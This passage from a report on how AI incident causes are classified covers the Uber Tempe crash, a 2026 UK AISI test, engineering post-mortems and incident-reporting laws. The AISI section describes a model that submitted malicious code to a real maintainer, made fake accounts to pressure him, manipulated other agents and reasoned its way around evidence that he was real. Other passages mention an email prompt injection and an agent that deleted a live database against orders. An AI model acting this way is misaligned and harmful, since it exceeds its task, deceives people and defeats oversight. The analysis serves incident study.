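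The logged speeds give a rough idea of how much this mattered. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was doing 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had taken full effect at once. At Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared, the car would have needed about 27 metres to stop, so it would have hit at roughly 17 mph instead of 39. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, which would have raised the impact speed to about 35 mph. Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore have achieved little.

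The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With its braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which is optimistic for a dark road.

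The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. For 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, the operator was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the phone was. The last of these glances began about six seconds before the impact and ended about one second before it. The operator told investigators that the distraction was the tablet used to interact with the driving system, but the tablet recorded no input from the operator in the last 19 minutes.

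Uber could have reviewed recordings from a camera pointed at the operator, but it rarely did. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two, and that Uber's testing unit had no formal safety plan or separate safety division.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of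 testing.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause doesn't mention the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian. The NTSB covers this in its separate findings, where it criticises Uber for not managing the risk from limitations the company had anticipated. An experimental system will make mistakes, so the NTSB concentrated on what Uber had put in place to catch them.

### Sorting the findings by the three questions

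| Finding | Did it produce the harm? | Workable measure known at the time? | Measure applied? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software lost track of Herzberg | Yes | Unknown, for a software repair | Unknown | No verdict |
| Uber's rules delayed and limited hard braking | Unknown | Yes | No | No verdict |
| Uber disabled Volvo's safety systems without fully replacing them | Probably | Probably | No | Probably a process failure |
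| The operator watched a phone | Yes | Yes | No | Process failure |
| Uber removed the second operator and rarely reviewed the video | Very probably | Yes | No | Process failure |
| Arizona had no safety review for applications to test | Unknown | Yes | No | No verdict |

The software is the hardest to judge. After the crash, Uber changed it to keep an object's earlier positions when the object was reclassified. Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The fix seems ordinary, since the old version already kept the positions of objects whose classification stayed the same. But the findings don't show that anyone at Uber had noticed the fault before March 2018. The fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and none of its 37 earlier crashes and incidents involved a self-driving Uber hitting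 a pedestrian.

A coder who considered only software repairs might therefore wrongly call the crash a capability gap. People were likely to cross there. The central reservation had four signs telling pedestrians not to cross and a brick pattern that looked like a path. Uber did not need to know how its software would fail in order to have somebody watching the road.

The verdict on the Volvo systems is only "probably" because Uber and Volvo had a technical reason for switching them off. Both companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo systems available during automated driving, so the problem was solvable. How much work this took would affect the verdict. Uber could also have built a full replacement into its own software, and the NTSB faults Uber for not doing so.

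Uber could have guarded against automation complacency by keeping the second operator and watching the video it was already recording. After the crash, it brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. These measures did not require a cure for complacency, which might look like a capability gap too because, as Hoffmann noted, researchers have no reliable way to stop people trusting machines too much.

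### What the database labels keep and lose

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 4* collects 25 press reports about the crash. A language model assigned its MIT labels, which are "AI", "unintentional", "post-deployment" and "lack of capability or robustness". The labels correctly record that the car was driving itself, nobody intended the death and the software performed badly. They leave out the operator, the missing second operator, the unwatched video and the disabled brakes, the failures Uber could most clearly have prevented.

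The labels "AI" and "post-deployment" are also doubtful. "AI" is hard to reconcile with the official probable cause, which consists entirely of a person's conduct. "Post-deployment" conflicts with the MIT team's definition of deployment as use by end users, because the developer was testing a prototype with its own employee. By that definition, the crash happened before deployment, even though it happened on a public road and killed a member of the public.

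The press reports help explain why a coder might choose these labels. The day after the crash, Quartz wrote that the car had hit a woman at a crosswalk, but the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. Later articles blamed a software bug, partly citing anonymous sources. Police records then shifted attention to the television show. A coder's choice between "AI" and "human" could easily depend on which of these articles came last. Even an article in The Register that drew on NTSB documents had a headline about the software's failure to account for jaywalkers.

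CSET's second taxonomy also classifies the incident as involving no intangible harm of special interest, which is correct but unrelated to the cause. Hoffmann's six mechanisms would work better because a coder could record both an AI failure and a failure of human oversight. Raji and colleagues' "missing safety features" is the best label for the disabled Volvo brakes. None of these schemes would show that Uber had removed the second operator from the car.

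### The UK security test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it was running capture-the-flag challenges, in which an AI agent tries to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real open-source software project unrelated to the challenge. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model submitted a malicious code change, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, and tried to manipulate other AI coding assistants.

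The maintainer refused the change, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) calls the incident serious but reports no real-world harm. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) summarises the conduct as severe overreach and dishonesty.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two challenges between 25 and 28 July, according to its technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about 21%.

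Several features of the test made this possible. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what they can do. AISI had also misconfigured the challenges so that they had no apparent solution, which it thinks pushed the models towards more extreme approaches. It had not explicitly forbidden this kind of conduct and explained, in a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training (training to act as people intend).

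Someone coding the incident from the August news reports alone would have known most of this about the test but very little about the model. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI was still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. This matters for the cause because clearer information should have stopped Mythos 5 if it attacked only because it had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise, but not if it would have attacked anyway.

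### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the scenario. When an agent works for a long time, it periodically replaces its full history with a summary and carries on from there. The researchers used these summaries to restart Mythos 5 at a chosen moment with different information:

1. They took the original record up to the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code, and produced a summary.
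2. They replaced misleading words in it, such as "persona" for a real person, with neutral ones.
3. They added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real.
4. They either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the responses, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would do harm. But with all 16, it still continued the attack in every run, where "continuing" included preparing an attack as well as carrying one out.

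Mistaken identity is therefore a poor explanation by itself. The model could answer correctly when asked and still act as if the answer were different. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a likely case of "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion depends on what would let the task continue. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, all of which supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence, though many human programmers keep one.

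In a further test, the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The researchers reasonably consider this concerning, but the drop from 25 runs to 3 is at least as important for anyone looking for a preventive measure. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. An instruction in the original prompt might also work better or worse than one in a summary.

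This is close to the evidence that Paeth and colleagues considered unattainable, because it shows what happens when one condition changes and the others stay the same. Volvo's simulation did something similar for the Tempe crash. Even a detailed news report can't do this, because it describes only what happened.

The replays began after the model had chosen its target and prepared the code, so they show more about what would have stopped the attack than about what started it. The clarifications covered the maintainer and the internet but not whether the challenge had a solution, so they don't show how much the faulty configuration contributed. The researchers also rely on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

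### Separating the model from the test

To find out how much the behaviour depended on the model, the researchers tested eight models, all with their safeguards off, on 100 simulated security challenges with the same kind of temptation.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given in runs where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
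| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The test conditions were much the same for every model, so they can't explain these differences. Mythos 5 was more disposed to attack. But the conditions in July were also necessary, since a model without internet access could not have reached the maintainer. As with the invented court citations, the incident required both causes.

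The reasons in the last column matter as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but this was mostly because it ran into practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same disposition might have tried. Coders would have no incident to record for GPT-5.5 and might wrongly conclude that it was as well behaved as Opus 5.5.

Even Opus 5.5's result is uncertain. The newer Anthropic models raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at recognising such tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on this point. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89% of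 its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

The comparison also can't show whether the safeguards would have prevented the incident. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that such safeguards are meant to block unsanctioned activity, and that testers turn them off to see what a model attempts without them. Testing the safeguards' effect would require running the same scenarios with them on.

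### Coding the UK incident

The facts of the UK incident are unusually clear, but the MIT and CSET categories still leave a coder with several choices:

| Category | One defensible code | Another |
|---|---|---|
| MIT entity | AI: the model chose its target and carried out the attack | Human: AISI gave it internet access and turned off safeguards |
| MIT intent | Intentional: the attack was a planned step towards the model's goal | Unintentional: the testers did not expect it |
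| MIT timing | Post-deployment: Anthropic had deployed Mythos 5 in June | Pre-deployment: this was a test, not use by end users |
| CSET level of harm | Near miss: the maintainer's refusal stopped the attack | Intangible harm: someone faced deception and pressure |
| Hoffmann's mechanism | AI failure: the model exceeded its task | Failure of human oversight: nobody stopped it while it was acting |

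Under the MIT rule, coders follow the source's presentation, so the code here depends on which AISI document they use. The October post is about alignment failures, which suggests "AI", while the August account of permissive testing could support "human". Coders could use "Other" for an ambiguous entity, but that would hide how well documented both the AI and human contributions are.

Intent is hard to code because the MIT definition depends on whether an outcome was expected but doesn't specify by whom. In the coders' usual cases, only one party's expectations matter. Here the model planned the attack and the testers had not anticipated it, so "intentional" is correct for the model and "unintentional" is correct for the testers.

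The first difficulty in applying CSET is deciding what harm was close to happening. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it might have damaged other people's computers, which would be tangible harm. But someone would have had to install it first, so a coder might doubt that the danger was imminent. This difficulty doesn't arise for intangible harm, for which CSET did not use these levels.

Hoffmann's mechanisms also fit awkwardly. Nobody at AISI or Anthropic wanted this harm, so the incident belongs under the unintentional mechanisms, yet the model's deception was deliberate in any ordinary sense. "AI failure" is also an odd name for a model pursuing its task too far. CSET's first taxonomy, which its creators abandoned, fits the incident better. A coder could choose "Specification", since the behaviour did not match what the testers wanted, and "Assurance", since they were not monitoring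 the model adequately.

### Whether a remedy was known

For the test environment, the evidence points to a process failure. Limiting an agent's internet access and monitoring its actions are ordinary security measures. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute introduced tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring and redesigned evaluations, and resumed most of its testing by about the start of October. These changes probably did not depend on new research, since they took about two months and left the tests usable.

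AISI could reply that it had not foreseen the danger. iTnews notes that AISI compared the incident to one that OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July, four days before the first of these runs. The disclosure was a warning, but four days is a short time to redesign a testing programme. The case for a process failure therefore rests more on how ordinary the precautions were. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts AISI's deliberate decision to allow internet access with Anthropic's own incidents that summer, in which a misconfigured test environment accidentally gave models internet access. A coder should distinguish the two, because checking the configuration would have prevented only the accidental access.

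The missing prohibition is harder to judge. Writing one would have taken almost no effort, and the replays suggest it would usually have worked. But AISI ran the replays afterwards, and before July it had some reason to think alignment training made such an instruction unnecessary. If no one had evidence to the contrary, leaving it out looks more like a reasonable mistake than a skipped precaution.

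The evidence does not support a verdict on the model's disposition. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, but call their evidence indirect. The lower rates in newer models might mean that Anthropic has since found a remedy, or only that the models recognise the test. Neither explanation would show that a remedy was available when Anthropic trained Mythos 5.

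The NTSB could trace the changing classifications of Herzberg to a specific rule in Uber's software, but nobody could rerun the crash with an attentive operator. AISI could restart Mythos 5 hundreds of times but could not find a rule in the model that explained its behavior. The NTSB was also independent of Uber, whereas AISI was investigating an incident in its own test. Anthropic's parallel study and a planned review by METR, an independent evaluator, only partly make up for this, since Anthropic also has a stake in the findings.

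Neither investigation settled what the developer could have done to the AI system itself before the incident. The Uber investigation did not establish whether an engineer had noticed that the software was discarding people's earlier positions. In the Mythos 5 case, AISI lacked the detailed training information needed to determine how Anthropic trained the model and what the company knew about the effects.

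## What company records and mandatory reports add

If anyone at Uber or Anthropic knew beforehand how to prevent the failures in Tempe and in the UK test, the evidence is probably in that company's fault tickets, change logs, test results and engineers' reviews of failures. Two research teams have coded incidents from records like these. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require developers to report some of what they know.

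### 150 failures with a documented root cause

When software fails in use, its engineers often write a post-mortem explaining what happened, why, and how they fixed it. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) analysed 150 reports on systems that combine several AI components. Typically, a retriever looks up documents, a language model writes an answer from them, and other software coordinates the steps. Of the reports, 97 came from the public post-mortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects. The other 53 were anonymised reports from businesses, covering 2024 and 2025. Every report had to include a root-cause analysis and describe a failure that affected users or triggered an alert to the engineer on duty.

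Two researchers independently coded where each failure began, how it spread, how long it took to detect, and its root cause. They then merged their codes into 23 failure modes in five categories:

| Category | Incidents | Most common failure mode | Share of all 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | The search index no longer matches the documents or the model | 10.7% |
| Generation | 31 | The model hallucinates because the retrieved documents are poor | 8.0% |
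| Tools | 29 | One slow outside service holds up everything else | 6.7% |
| Orchestration | 28 | The software retries a failed step forever, or gets stuck | 6.0% |
| Integration | 24 | Data changes type as it passes between components | 5.3% |

The coders reached a high kappa of 0.84, but only after two rounds of reconciling their differences. Two new coders using the same codebook might agree less.

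The root-cause analyses allow much more specific labels than press reports do. At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the search index with a new embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can compare meanings. Nobody updated the part of the system that converted users' questions, so it kept using the old model. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41, and for nine days the system wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents, until a user complained. An outsider who saw only the answers would probably have blamed the language model.

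This was probably a process failure, because using matching models for the index and the questions is a basic requirement of such a system and needs no new research. In their experiments, Paul and Nandy used an automatic check that reacted when average similarity fell below 0.62. A similar check would probably have caught this drop on the first day. They don't report whether the team knew the job could switch models, or whether anyone had proposed such a check and postponed it.

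The experiments are useful evidence on whether a safeguard works. Paul and Nandy built a system with six components, introduced a fault for each of the 23 failure modes, and ran 100 trials with and without each safeguard. Checking data types wherever components meet prevented 92% of integration failures. A "circuit breaker", which stops sending requests to a component that keeps failing, cut the average number of components a failure reached from 3.8 to 0.4.

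Paul and Nandy cite descriptions of circuit breakers from 2014 and 2018, which a coder could use as evidence that the basic measure was known by 2024. Their own experiment was published in 2026, so it can't show what an engineer knew in 2024. The AI version of a circuit breaker is harder to date, because it has to react to poor answers as well as error messages.

A documented root cause can still be wrong. In one of the reports, an exact comparison supposedly failed because a threshold changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 when it passed from a Python program to a TypeScript one and back. Both languages normally store those two numbers as the same value, so the explanation can't be right as Paul and Nandy give it.

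Paul and Nandy also excluded organisational failures, such as too few staff on call, from their taxonomy. In one incident, software retried a failing request all weekend and ran up $2,400 in charges. It lacked exponential backoff (waiting longer after each failed attempt), which Paul and Nandy describe as a common first precaution. The report therefore contains most of the evidence for a process failure, but its label, "infinite retry", describes only what the software did.

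### Microsoft's incident tickets

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, used the system in which Microsoft's engineers log and discuss faults. They collected hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 involving services such as Azure OpenAI, through which businesses use GPT models. To study causes, they selected severe incidents with a detailed root-cause analysis. Company policy prevented them from publishing the number, so readers can't work out a margin of error for these shares:

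| Root cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Worn-out processors |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Engineers set up too few copies of a model during maintenance |
| Code bugs | 21.5% | The software accepts badly formatted training data |
| Customers' incorrect use | 14.1% | Inefficient queries overload the service |
| Operators' errors | 12.7% | Expired credentials |

Two of the researchers labelled the incidents and agreed on root causes with a kappa of 0.93. They reported the best agreement from several rounds of labelling, so the figure is probably too high. They also labelled each incident with only its most prominent cause, even when several applied.

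These incidents differ greatly from the harms in public databases. About half involved slow or failing services, and another 36% were failures to deploy a model or other resource. The service returned bad output or its content filter malfunctioned in only 14.5%. Most of these incidents would never become AIID entries, because a slow service seldom does the kind of harm that the AIID records. But voice-cloning fraud may produce no fault ticket, since the software is working normally. Researchers therefore can't use the 27.2% for infrastructure to correct the causes that annotators infer from the news.

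The tickets are more useful as a warning about such inferences. Chen and colleagues found that faulty processors can make a model produce gibberish, and that configuration errors, code defects and misuse can also cause unexpected output. Li and colleagues' codebook for generative AI incidents puts gibberish under development and evaluation, but the cause may be a data centre fault that occurs long after development has ended.

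The fix for an incident is also a poor guide to its cause. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6% by changing code. More often they improvised (22.4%) or rolled back to an earlier version (15.2%), because they needed to restore the service quickly. A company may therefore end a failure before it knows the cause.

At Microsoft, engineers or customers, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Chen and colleagues give two reasons: nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. Because users were often the ones who spotted bad answers, a company's records may omit failures that users never recognised or didn't bother to report.

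Some tickets came with a troubleshooting guide, and engineers resolved these faster. If a guide is older than the incident, the company already knew about that kind of failure and had a response. This is close to what a coder needs, although a guide to restoring a service may not explain how to prevent the failure. In one example, the automatically collected data showed that an application's secret keys had expired. Keys have a known expiry date, so somebody could have renewed them in time. Chen and colleagues used the guides only to compare repair times, but the same records might show how often a failure repeated one the company already understood.

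### Reconstructing what an agent did

An AI agent, which takes actions such as sending email or running code, leaves a longer trail than a chatbot. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a way of investigating that trail, based on methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields. They group causes into three kinds:

- **System factors** come from how the developer built the agent. They include its training data, its standing instructions and the code around the model.
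- **Contextual factors** come from the particular task, such as a vague request, a tool with too many permissions or a web page containing malicious instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one incorrectly.

Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, and the other factors help explain them. Ezell and colleagues use the term only to describe behaviour and do not claim that agents think as people do.

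They illustrate the framework with EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported to Microsoft. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data. Public information shows that Copilot's filters missed the instructions, but not whether the model mistook them for the user's request or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Investigators would need to know this to judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate.

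Ezell and colleagues list the evidence that would help:

| Evidence | Contents | What a coder could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, outside information, the model's written reasoning, its actions and their times | What failed, and in what order |
| System documents and access | Exact version, change logs, test results, safeguards, and a way to rerun the model | What the developer had tested and installed by a given date |
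| Tool information | Permissions, errors, and the tool's state before and after | Whether tighter permissions could have prevented the harm |

The right-hand column applies the framework's list to the questions in this reference. The framework is designed to identify which factors contributed to an incident, not when anyone learned of a remedy. It also lacks the separate levels for organisational influence and unsafe supervision found in the aviation scheme it cites. If a manager released an agent without a filter that engineers had recommended, an analysis using the framework would record poor filtering as a system factor but might leave out the manager's decision.

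Companies also delete logs. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. It had agreements with some business customers to store nothing. If a harm comes to light in a lawsuit a year later, the log may be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when an agent does riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions.

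Full access to a company's records doesn't guarantee that investigators can identify the cause of an incident. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI had all the records but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined to cause the problem.

### The Agent Incident Registry

A database can include more detailed fields without access to company files. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. The fields cover how the problem began, how independently the agent was acting, what safeguard was present, whether something bypassed it, and what anyone did afterwards.

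The safeguard fields come closer than most public taxonomies to recording whether someone applied a preventive measure. But the sources contained nothing about how safeguards performed in 390 of the 487 records (80%), and the extent of the agent's access to tools was unknown in all of them. Kumar and colleagues sensibly exclude these fields from their statistics. When a source doesn't mention a safeguard, they code it as "unknown" instead of assuming that there was none. This suggests that adding fields to a public database achieves little unless someone also supplies the information to fill them.

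In one record, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The agent had issued several consequential commands without separate approval for each. Requiring approval would have been workable if Replit offered that option at the time or could easily have added it. Anyone classifying the incident would need to know which was the case, and whether the decision to require approval belonged to Replit or its customer.

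The registry could help more with dates. It includes 199 "responsible disclosures", in which someone usually found a weakness and disclosed it before it harmed anyone. Only two involved actual harm. If attackers later exploit the same weakness, the registry can give that event its own record. A coder could then link the two records to establish a date by which the weakness was known, and the original report might also describe a fix.

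Kumar and colleagues had a second person review every record, but the reviewer could see the existing labels, so they did not measure independent agreement. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how serious these incidents appear.

### What reporting schemes require about cause

Reporting rules could fill some of these gaps, because the person completing the report may have the logs. How much the rules help depends on what they require that person to disclose.

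The OECD published 29 criteria for incident reports in 2025 as a common framework across countries. According to Sidhu and colleagues, reporters state whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. They can choose categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error, and describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. CSET's proposal from the same year covers near misses and more technical detail, including the system's model card and data documentation. These documents might contain a dated warning, like the more specific model cards that Rao and colleagues collected.

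In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has boxes for what went wrong, the likely cause and the remedial actions taken. In the final report, the provider gives possible root causes. The provider also has to state whether it has reviewed its risk assessment and whether the assessment is "still adequate". This is the closest the form comes to recording what the provider knew before the incident, because the original assessment might list the danger and a planned safeguard. But the provider only has to report the results of the review, and the form has no box for the original assessment.

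Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", have a separate reporting duty. Ezell and colleagues quote the third draft of the EU's code of practice for these models, which would have developers report the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, as far as they could reconstruct them. At that stage the EU had not specified how to carry out the analysis. It published a reporting template for these models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

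California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones. It covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their theft or alteration, resulting in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

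New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. Under SB 53, a report consists of the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally, so a developer could comply without explaining the cause. The UK test would probably not have qualified, because the model deceived an outside programmer, not its developer, and nobody was injured.

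Sidhu and colleagues propose their own template, with a field for "known limitations or safety measures". Reporters can also select organisational context and gaps in governance as suspected factors. The template would help a coder more than the official forms, but the limitations field is optional and doesn't require a date. A limitation the developer discovered while investigating the incident could appear there alongside one it had known about for years.

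| Scheme | What failed? | Was a workable measure known beforehand? | Did the responsible party apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD criteria | Detailed categories | No specific question in Sidhu and colleagues' account | Partly, through "human error" and "overreliance" |
| CSET proposal | Technical documents and context | Perhaps, in the attached documents | Perhaps, in the attached documents |
| EU draft form for high-risk systems | Likely cause, then root causes | Only indirectly, through the risk assessment | No specific field |
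| Third draft of the EU code | Chain of events and root-cause analysis | Only if the analysis covers it | Only if the analysis covers it |
| California's SB 53 | Short description | No specific field | No specific field |
| Sidhu and colleagues' template | Technical and organisational factors | Optional field without a date | Perhaps, in the same field |

### Which duties apply, and who will see the reports

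*Article 73* of the European Union's AI Act gives a provider up to 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes before it informs the authorities. This rule could preserve evidence that a quick return to an earlier version might destroy.

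Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their designs change significantly. Many of these reports are therefore unlikely to appear before 2028.

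The other duties are further along. The one for general-purpose models with systemic risk has applied since August 2025. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, with a 15-day deadline, and that the New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline. These laws cover only a few large developers, so they would not have required a report on the Arkansas care algorithm or the arrests in Detroit.

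The public will probably see little of what companies report. Under Article 73, providers report to national authorities, which notify the European Commission, but the article doesn't require anyone to publish the reports. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. The state's emergency office will instead publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. A summary could include the number of incidents by cause, but outsiders couldn't check how the causes were assigned.

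The best public evidence from Europe may come from enforcement. The EU's AI Office, which supervises some AI systems directly, must publish its non-compliance decisions, including the parties' names and the main content. These would be official findings, like the Dutch regulator's decision on Clearview AI. They would cover only cases where the office had acted against a company, so they would include many process failures and few capability gaps.

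### The missing dates

Two companies could truthfully submit almost identical forms for different kinds of failure. Suppose two companies in the EU each report that their agent leaked customers' data because it obeyed instructions hidden in an email. Both give inadequate filtering as the root cause, and both installed a better filter on 10 June. At one company, engineers invented the filter after the leak. At the other, they had finished it in March, but managers postponed its release. The first leak may have been a capability gap, while the second was a process failure.

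A few more fields would separate them:

- the measure that would have prevented the failure or, if the provider knows of none, where it looked
- the date of the earliest document that describes the measure, and who had that document
- whether the responsible party could have used the measure at the time of the incident
- whether the measure was in place and working and, if not, who decided against it and why

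The holder matters because other companies can't use a fix that one company keeps secret. The simplest addition to the EU form would be the date when someone at the company first proposed each corrective action. In the example, one company would write June and the other March or earlier.

Another part of the European Union's omnibus may create some of these records before anything goes wrong. If one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell that company about the system's "known limitations and failure modes", unless the provider had clearly ruled out such a change. A dated notice would show what both companies knew about a weakness, though not necessarily whether they knew of a remedy.

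### Burden, confidentiality and candour

Ezell and colleagues point out that developers can investigate their own systems thoroughly but have poor incentives to share some of their findings. This is the argument for fuller mandatory reports, since a regulator can require the same analysis from every developer. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the purpose of reporting as early warning and accountability. Recording whether a remedy already existed would serve both purposes, because a regulator could warn other companies to apply it and penalise one that had ignored it.

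The burden of reporting every incident is a serious objection to requiring it. Microsoft alone logged hundreds of thousands of incidents related to generative AI in under four years, and no regulator could read a causal analysis of each. Limiting the duty to serious harm keeps the number manageable, but it excludes near misses, in which a safeguard may have worked, and small harms that add up across many people. Adding a few fields to reports that companies must already write would be much less of a burden. Under Article 73, the provider already has to investigate, and it can submit an incomplete report and finish it later.

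Confidentiality is a harder problem. Logs may contain users' private conversations, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes identify people in data even after a company has removed their names. A description of an unrepaired weakness could also help attackers. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the report and giving investigators the full version on request. Outsiders would then have to trust the investigators, who may lack the technical expertise to analyse AI incidents in depth. Publishing trends and parts of the data would help. Those parts could often include the date of a proposed fix, which reveals little about users or the system's design.

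The most difficult objection is that companies would be giving evidence against themselves by filling in the missing fields. The Commission's draft form states that submitting it is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident. For general-purpose models, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. These assurances protect the act of reporting, but an injured person's lawyer would still want to use a statement that the company had a fix before the incident. Ezell and colleagues warn that uncertainty about liability already discourages companies from documenting incidents. Some managers would prefer that engineers not put a safeguard proposal in writing if it could later prove negligence.

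Aviation partly avoids this problem with a separate, voluntary channel. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects safety reports from pilots and others and removes their names. People can then be frank about their mistakes, but the regulator can't use the reports to hold a particular company accountable. A similar channel for AI might reveal many skipped precautions, but voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, as Kumar and colleagues note of NASA's system.

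For serious incidents, regulators could rely less on confessions by asking for existing documents, such as test results, fault tickets and change logs. Engineers wrote most of these before they had any reason to be defensive. The AI Office can order the companies it supervises to keep such documents, but an order that comes after the incident can't recover what a company has already deleted.

Companies also have a motive to blame an incident on a capability gap, because it is a good defence to say that nobody knew how to prevent it. A regulator with reports from several developers could check this claim by looking for a measure that a competitor was already using at the time of the incident and that the company could have used too.
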